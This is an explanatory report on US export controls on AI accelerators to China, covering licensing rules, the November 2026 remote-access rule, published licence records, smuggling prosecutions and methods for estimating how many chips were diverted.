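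| Cloud customers will not pass on models trained on the chips without permission | The cloud company's assurance |

The laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. This also lets the US government collect its payment as an import duty. Chips that go straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

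The last condition applies to buyers that run cloud services. Unless BIS agrees, neither the buyer nor its customers may transfer the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of any model trained on the chips to a user the licence does not name. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition forbids this for a model trained on a licensed cloud company's H200s, but an outsider would have trouble proving which chips a developer had used.

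Most of the conditions protect American supply or confirm the chip's speed, and BIS can check those reasonably well. But the conditions meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military depend mainly on what the buyer tells the exporter.

### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company can also order chips through a subsidiary abroad, for example in Singapore. BIS introduced a licence requirement for such orders in November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system. Four months later it said it would not enforce that system, so some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

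In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the buyer itself is somewhere else. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". This requirement, one of the most important parts of the control, had been open to dispute for a year, and the chips exporters sold in that time could stay where they were.

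Under the January policy and the guidance together, BIS reviews an application case by case if Tencent, the Chinese internet company, orders H200s from the United States for a data centre in Shenzhen. It applies a presumption of denial if Tencent wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason for treating the order for Malaysia more strictly.

### The November rule on renting

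Neither measure covered a Chinese company that rented the chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in the data centre, and only instructions and results crossed the border.

On 19 November 2026 BIS began to require a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate.

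The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12,000,000. The B300 scores highest in its 4-bit format, where it performs about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second, for a TPP of about 60,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | About 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks are enough. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The same job would take about five months on 758 H800s. A Chinese customer can therefore stay below the limit and still rent enough chips to run finished models, do research or slowly train a respectable model, but frontier training in 2026 takes far more.

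The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network and operate as one. A customer that only wants to run finished models could rent 150 B300s from each of five unconnected operators, because that work is easy to split. Splitting a large training run between them would be much harder, so the rule probably restricts training models more than running them.

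Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network displays. BIS considers these a smaller threat. But the same accelerators can run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, and the operator may not be able to tell which its customer is doing.

The rule separately requires exporters to get a licence to send accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers likely places for diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction, but they are not exempt from the rule on renting to Chinese companies. BIS also threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate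 evasion and to lower their status in the export-control system.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to apply a rule on remote access to AI technology that it did not write. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS licenses chips and knows the older regulations best, but it will have to interpret another department's wording.

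### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company is building a data centre in Johor. It orders 1,000 B300s from a server builder and plans to rent 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. Those 500 chips have a combined TPP of about 30 million.

In October 2026 the server builder could have shipped this order without a licence, because the buyer was Malaysian, BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia, and renting out the chips was not an export. The builder would have needed a licence if it had known that the tenant was working on weapons or for military intelligence. It would also have needed one if the Singapore subsidiary had bought the chips itself, even though the tenant would have used them in the same way.

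The same order now needs a licence because of both the destination and the planned use. Small changes in the facts affect the answer.

| Buyer and tenant | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator with no Chinese tenant | No licence | Licence for the destination |
| Malaysian operator, Chinese tenant with 150 B300s | No licence | Licence for the destination |
| Malaysian operator, Chinese tenant with 500 B300s | No licence | Licence for the destination and the use |
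| American-owned operator, Chinese tenant with 500 B300s | No licence | Licence for the use only |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, using the chips itself | Licence | Licence |

If the chips are already running in Johor, the operator has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence for the Chinese tenant. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". If it had no Chinese tenant when it bought the chips and finds one later, it needs a licence before giving that tenant more than 12,000,000 TPP. US law can apply to a Malaysian company because it treats a change of use within a country as a kind of transfer, and because the chips remain subject to US rules after the sale, even if they are built into a foreign-made server.

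The United States cannot easily send an inspector to Johor or collect a fine there, but it can stop the operator from getting the new accelerators it will want in a year or two. That threat would be much weaker if the operator could buy comparable chips from Huawei.

Morrison Foerster warn that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore be reluctant to apply for a licence, because applying could draw attention to a business it had believed to be legal.

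### What a seller has to know

The rule on renting depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the company knowingly ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

Suppose the Johor operator's tenant is a company that two people registered in Singapore four months ago. It wants 500 B300s for a year, pays from a Hong Kong bank account and says its owners are private investors. If the operator's sales staff have written to one another that all the tenant's engineers are in Hangzhou, the operator very probably has knowledge, regardless of the contract's terms. If the operator asked for ownership records, received convincing forgeries and checked them against the public register, it probably does not. Many real cases will fall in between, with an operator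 that noticed something odd but asked only one cursory question.

BIS's November rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A data centre operator that never asked who owned its tenant will have difficulty defending itself. But a company register in an offshore jurisdiction may list only a lawyer, and a private data centre cannot force anyone to disclose the owner, so the operator has a stronger defence when a Chinese buyer hides its ownership well.

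The destination requirement avoids this weakness because an exporter needs a licence to send the chips to Malaysia whatever it believes about the buyer. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export even if the company acted in good faith, although criminal prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation. In its May guidance, BIS likewise describes the headquarters requirement without mentioning what the seller knew, so a seller whose customer concealed a Chinese parent may still have broken the rule. Because asking questions cannot entirely remove this risk, an honest seller has good reason to want a licence even when it is unsure whether it needs one.

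This helps explain why BIS added the five countries to a rule that already restricted renting worldwide. A licence application lets officials review the transaction before the chips leave. They can consult intelligence that the seller has never seen, but the application doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Who received H200 licences

Little information about individual AI chip licences was public until 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export controls, published licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the current export-control law.

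Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to China, about 26% of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026) reports that 579,868 of the approved chips were H200s. That many H200s would fill about 765 data centres to the limit that the November rule sets for renting to Chinese companies. The US government was willing to let Chinese companies own far more of this older chip than it now lets them rent from any one operator without a licence.

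All four of those companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and BIS uses a separate definition of a military user. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Still, the January rule was supposed to exclude military users, and the Pentagon and BIS seem to view some of the same companies rather differently.

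New Matrix, a much smaller company in Beijing, is a more troubling case. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared it to receive H200s although its office appeared vacant. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) adds that the approval was for assembling servers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund. The Commerce Department had put the fund on the Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses, and reports ties to sanctioned military suppliers.

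A licensing officer can refuse an application or ask for more information without proof of wrongdoing. An empty office does not prove that a company is a front, since a new business may not have moved in yet. A link between owners also did not automatically bring New Matrix under the Entity List's restrictions, especially since BIS had suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies in November 2025, before the H200 approvals began. But the January rule requires the exporter to describe the recipient's physical security, so somebody should have noticed if there was no equipment or staff to secure. The House committee also says Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, but the request may not have been approved, and the companies may not have been fronts.

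None of these reports shows that a licensed H200 reached a Chinese weapons laboratory, and for some time few were delivered to anyone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible. By November, according to Mills's summary of the Times report, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law those chips are already in China. If the figure is right, the Chinese government's wish to support its own chipmakers has kept more H200s out of mainland data centres than the American licensing conditions have.

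### Destination, headquarters or use

A chip's destination is the easiest fact to establish, because every shipment has a delivery address, but it is a crude guide to risk. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur and a smuggler's front company now need the same permission, while operators can move to a country that isn't on the list. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries and whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. The five governments can also object that an American company can build in Johor without a destination licence while its Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, so it can fairly argue that Washington should have made more use of its cooperation. The exemption for American companies has a practical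 basis, because BIS can examine and punish a company in the United States much more easily than a foreign one.

A test based on a company's headquarters more directly addresses the stated concern, Chinese companies' access to computing power, and spares most Malaysian buyers. But companies can move their headquarters or conceal where they are based. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Such a move may be an honest commercial decision, and regulators using this test would have to accept it or examine where founders, engineers and investors come from. Restrictions based on founders' nationality would be unfair and hard to administer.

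The end-use test most directly targets the harm the government wants to prevent, but a cloud company often cannot tell what its customers use the chips for. It may know how many chips a customer has rented and how much electricity they draw without knowing what model the customer is training. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' confidential work, which many would refuse to allow. The TPP limit is a sensible compromise because the company can check compliance using its own contracts.

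Cloud companies can reasonably complain about the deadline, the uncertain treatment of linked sites and the cost of tracing owners. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, writes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes these duties harder to carry out. A company that can't get an answer about a doubtful tenant may guess or turn away every Chinese customer.

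The cloud companies' broader objection is that Chinese competitors will take the business. Oracle made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It was a strong argument against restricting most of the world, but it is weaker against a rule aimed at large Chinese tenants, because China's own suppliers are short of accelerators for the home market. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomes the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying it closes loopholes that China had used for years.

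He is right about the loophole. It made little sense to require a licence when a Chinese subsidiary bought 500 accelerators in Malaysia but not when it rented them. The headquarters test and the TPP limit fix this at a tolerable cost. The case for the five-country requirement is weaker because it depends on officials finding hidden owners whom sellers have missed. In the New Matrix case, officials had an application to review, the owners' links were in Chinese corporate records, and the fund was on the Commerce Department's list.

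## Tracing AI chips diverted to China

Licensing officers can examine only the sales for which someone requests a license. Smugglers don't apply, and most of what the public knows about them comes from criminal cases, in which prosecutors publish invoices, text messages and sometimes photographs. Complaints and indictments contain accusations that prosecutors still have to prove, and a guilty plea is an admission only by the person who makes it. As of early December 2026, most of the money alleged to be involved in these cases had been neither proven in court nor admitted.

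### Front companies in Tampa, Los Angeles and Houston

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four defendants bought Nvidia chips through a front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, which never took part in a property deal. A third supplied the chips through an electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors allege that the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, lied about their destination and received over $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Agents arrested all four defendants in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes the supplier's company as a licensed distributor of Nvidia chips,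 so checking that the seller was authorised would not have exposed the scheme.

The Los Angeles case started with a criminal complaint in August 2025 against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company founded shortly after the controls began. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the goods at tens of millions of dollars. Investigators compared export records with business records and found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX had received payments from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China but none from the freight companies. Investigators then searched the office and found phones with messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to avoid US law.

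The Sun Malaysia adds that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from the server builder Super Micro and falsely named customers in Singapore and Japan. One invoice, for $28,453,855, listed a Singaporean buyer that did not exist at its stated address, and US officers in Singapore could not confirm that the goods had arrived. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiracy that January. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June a court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day. Both reports appear to concern the ALX case.

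The Houston case is the best documented. Its main buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

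The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu first paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. For the second deal, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 chips, this time naming a Thai AI company as the user. In February 2025 BIS agents in Atlanta detained the goods when Hsu tried to export them.

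Some of the following account is still only alleged. Prosecutors say that Fanyue Gong, who ran a small IT company in New York, directed warehouse workers to cover Nvidia's labels with the name SANDKYAN, a company that doesn't exist. The group allegedly declared the chips as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, and from there they probably went to China. In May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them. Someone linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom and asked to have the goods inspected first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organised the inspection team. After an associate of the group paid the ransom, three lorries came for the chips, and agents detained the chips again. Gong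 and Yuan pleaded not guilty.

The $160 million includes chips that never left the United States. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that Hao Global paid its supplier only $53 million, and the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash by the time it announced the case. The chips that reached China were probably worth far less than $160 million. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and his compliance assurances.

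### EarthMade and a failed order for Thailand

Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, faces a much larger accusation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced Lui's arrest on 1 October on three counts. Prosecutors allege that EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, submitted false documents about their users and destinations, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months, which is odd because shipping companies normally get paid to move servers rather than buying them.

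One shipment of 27 servers, which cost about $7.6 million, went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, another member of the scheme later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. An FBI official said that Lui had sold technology to the Chinese government, which is a stronger claim than the account of this shipment supports. Lui has not been convicted of anything.

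In March 2026, prosecutors in Atlanta brought a case over an alleged smuggling attempt that failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order, on behalf of a Thai company, for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained restricted chips. One defendant, Tommy Shad English, signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. He then asked the seller to copy two partners into an email about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one partner's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chipmaker's reviewers could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through.

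In *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks worked well. They did work here, but the mistake that raised suspicion was unusually careless. Two months after the failed review, English could still approach the same seller for 500 more servers in the name of a second Thai company, though that order also failed.

### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

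The largest case concerns servers from a publicly traded American manufacturer widely identified as Super Micro. Prosecutors first charged three people in March 2026: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in South-East Asia order the servers and claim to be their user. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China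 in the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The charges do not specify how much of the remaining $2 billion worth also went there, although news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 of the servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the staff had inspected non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December 2025, the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

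Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

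On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly paid for servers and arranged their shipment to China for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

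*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, another of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. If they are right, the same businessman traded in both AI servers and weapons electronics. Nobody has alleged that the Nvidia chips went into missiles. A missile designer would be more likely to use them to run simulations or train a model.

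In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, on 24 August 2026 over exports of AI servers to China, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of 130 B300 servers allegedly entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 592 of Nvidia's best accelerators.

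| Case | Goods that reached China, as alleged or admitted | Wider dealings | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100s | H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s, stopped before export | Four people charged |
| Los Angeles (ALX) | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | A $28.5 million invoice to a company missing from its address | Apparently one guilty plea and a sentence of a year and a day |
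| Houston (Hao Global) | A first shipment worth $10.8 million, and probably more through Canada | $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| EarthMade | Servers worth more than $300 million | $176 million received from shipping companies | Lui charged |
| Atlanta | None | 1,250 servers sought in two failed orders | Three people charged |
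| Super Micro | Servers worth at least $510 million | $2.5 billion bought by one company | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao at large |
| Taiwan | 74 B300 servers | 130 servers in total | Nine people charged |

Prosecutors do not always win these arguments. The five American cases that EconoTimes reviewed include guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

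### Warning signs for an investigator

The schemes used similar methods, so an investigator with access to the right records could look for the same signs in other sales, although each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is new, long inactive or in an unrelated business | ALX, Hao Global, Janford | Seller and bank | Many AI companies are new |
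| The money comes from someone other than the stated user | ALX, Hao Global, EarthMade | Bank, and sometimes the seller | A parent company or lender may pay |
| The goods go to a freight company | ALX | Carrier and customs | Freight companies handle much ordinary trade |
| Nobody can find or verify the user | ALX, the Atlanta order | Seller and export officers | An address may be out of date |
| The label does not match the goods | Hao Global's associates, ALX | Warehouse and customs | Clerks make mistakes |
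| The servers stay in a warehouse | The Super Micro buyer | Auditor | A data centre may open late |

Hao Global had been inactive for ten years when it began ordering millions of dollars' worth of chips in October 2024. It gave a fake address and worked from a vacant office suite, so a visit would have raised serious doubts. The matching $1.5 million payments were even better evidence, but Lenovo saw only the one from Hao Global. The bank could see both but had no particular reason to know about export controls on baseboards. This difficulty is common because the seller holds the certificate, the bank has the payment records, the carrier knows the address and the government has the export filing. Investigators usually combine this information only after something else has made them suspicious.

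The 2,107 servers should have raised the question of why a buyer would leave them in a warehouse. If they were real machines with eight chips each, they contained nearly 17,000 accelerators, worth about $590 million at the price EarthMade paid. At the common 2025 rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, an owner who left them idle was losing roughly $800,000 a day. An inspector who counts boxes can miss a replica, but a buyer's lack of an electricity contract for the 12 megawatts or more that real servers would need is grounds for suspicion. How inspections can detect staged goods belongs under methods of checking chips after sale.

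Several of these investigations depended on luck or on the smugglers' mistakes. Agents in Houston had a tip, and their suspects paid a ransom to the government. The Atlanta group copied the wrong person into an email. The known cases also overrepresent schemes that involve the United States, where agents can search offices and read export filings. Lennart Heim, who also estimated Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, told The Wire China that the Houston scheme stood out because people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this group worked inside the country where law enforcement is most active. A server built in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia may never appear in an American export record. Until the November 2026 licensing rule, sending it to most Malaysian buyers was also legal unless someone planned to send it on to China.

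### The gap in Nvidia's Singapore sales

Company accounts cover every sale, so they seem to offer a way round this problem. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) describes a mismatch in Nvidia's accounts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore brought in $23.7 billion, 18% of Nvidia's total revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue.

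Total revenue was about $130 billion, so 2% is $2.6 billion. At least $21 billion worth of goods was therefore invoiced to Singapore but delivered elsewhere. That figure is not necessarily the size of the smuggling trade, though some commentary has come close to treating it that way.

Nvidia says that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere. This is plausible because many multinational companies run their Asian purchasing from Singapore. If an American cloud company's Singaporean subsidiary buys chips for a data centre in Texas, the whole sale adds to the gap without anyone breaking a rule. The accounts would look the same whether 5% of the $21 billion, or about $1 billion worth, went illegally to China or none of it did.

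The delivery address often belongs to a server builder, so it doesn't reliably show where the chips end up. To find diversion, an investigator would have to match each invoice with its first delivery address and then with the place where the chips were installed. Nvidia's accounts don't include the installation site.

The gap also misses known smuggling. Hao Global and EarthMade were both American companies. Hao Global received its chips in North Carolina, and EarthMade's alleged exports left from Los Angeles. The country on the invoice and the country of first delivery would have matched in both cases, so the schemes would have added nothing to the Singapore gap. Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead, which makes Singapore less prominent in the figures but does not affect where chips go. The company acknowledges in its latest annual report that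 "the end customer and shipping location may be different".

In February 2025 Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use servers bought through Singapore. The country's law minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and had been sent on to Malaysia, which might not have been their final destination. The case rested on alleged false statements about individual orders, which the revenue figures don't show.

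### Estimating the total

Researchers can estimate the total in several ways, each with its own bias. Seizures and prosecutions are the firmest evidence. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, adds up four American cases and gets about $974 million. The sum is useful as an order of magnitude, but it combines figures that measure different things. The Tampa figure of $3.89 million counts payments from China instead of the value of the chips, and the $160 million from Houston includes chips that agents intercepted.

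Counting the chips that allegedly reached China gives a better lower bound. EarthMade's 27 servers cost about $280,000 each, so $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips at eight per server. The $510 million of Super Micro servers would contain about 14,500 chips at the same price, or about 8,000 if they were newer machines costing $500,000 each. The Tampa chips, Houston's first shipment, the H100s that ALX bought and the Taiwanese servers together add fewer than 2,000. The total is about 18,000 to 25,000 chips over roughly three years, but most of that count is based on charges that prosecutors have not yet proved.

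The true number is almost certainly higher, because nobody catches every smuggler. To get from the floor to a total, a researcher has to divide it by the share of smuggling that investigators detect:

**Total smuggled = amount detected ÷ share detected**

If investigators detected 20,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 40,000 if they caught half of them and 400,000 if they caught one in twenty. No one has a good way of measuring that share. It also changes over time, since cases come to light months or years after the shipments. A sudden increase in prosecutions may reflect more smuggling or better policing.

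Researchers can also search Chinese online shops and electronics markets for restricted chips and record the quantities and prices listed. A listing proves little on its own, because the chip may have entered China before the controls, several brokers may advertise the same stock, and some sellers have no stock. Prices are more informative. A small premium over the American price suggests that supply is plentiful, although weak demand would also keep the premium small.

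Researchers find customs mismatches by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. If Taiwan reports far more servers going to Malaysia than Malaysia reports receiving or can plausibly use, some of the servers may have gone elsewhere. But customs codes group AI servers with many ordinary computers, and countries treat goods in transit differently. If a smuggler declares baseboards as adapters, they also won't appear in the category the researcher is examining.

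Interviews with suppliers can reveal deals that leave no public record. In 2024, a vendor told The New York Times about a single sale of servers with more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips for $103 million. Suppliers know the market firsthand, but they have a reason to exaggerate their business. Researchers can also count the same chips more than once. If three brokers each handle the same 500 chips and each reports the sale, adding up their reports gives 1,500.

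In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined this kind of evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred these numbers from reported deals and sellers, and from assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported. The top of their range is at least twenty times the bottom, which is about what one would expect given the uncertainty over detection. With a range this wide, the median deserves much less weight than it usually gets in political debate.

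A month later the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in April 2025. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. This claim is narrower than the CNAS estimate and firmer because of the contracts, though not every contract ends in a delivery.

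The two figures are hard to compare because one counts chips and the other dollars. According to the same reporting, sellers in China were asking about $500,000 for a server with eight B200s. If the $1 billion from those three months all went on such servers, it would buy 2,000 of them, or 16,000 chips, which is 64,000 chips a year. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100, so a year's chips would be equivalent to nearly 150,000 H100s. That is close to the CNAS median for the year before, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the three months may have been unusually busy and the CNAS total mixes chips of different speeds.

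Changes in what counts as smuggling widen the ranges further. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent restricted chips in Malaysia, so an estimate of all the foreign computing power available to Chinese companies should include those chips, but an estimate of smuggling should not. Licensed and unlicensed shipments can also now contain identical goods. The Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales to China on the same day that prosecutors revealed the Houston case, in which many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

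Nvidia argues that the trade matters less than these numbers suggest. Its spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that the company doesn't support or repair restricted products. Heim partly agrees, because he thinks schemes like the one in Houston are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips needed for frontier development. But he says a few thousand chips may still go to research institutes or military users that run simulations on smaller systems. The Super Micro allegations weaken Nvidia's argument because they involve half a billion dollars' worth of servers diverted within a few weeks, a larger operation than Hao Global's.

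### What Nvidia's chief executive said

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's latest systems weighed nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves very carefully. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He described the supply chain as vast and complicated, with leaks along the way.

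Public evidence of diversion existed by the time of Huang's first statement. Newspapers had interviewed smugglers in 2024, and Singapore had charged its three suspects in February 2025. If the Super Micro charges are accurate, half a billion dollars' worth of servers was moving to China in the weeks before Huang spoke. He may not have known about those shipments, which prosecutors say the group hid from the manufacturer's compliance staff. The weight of the system was a weak argument, since the alleged smugglers used freight companies and many of them dealt in single boards or eight-chip servers.

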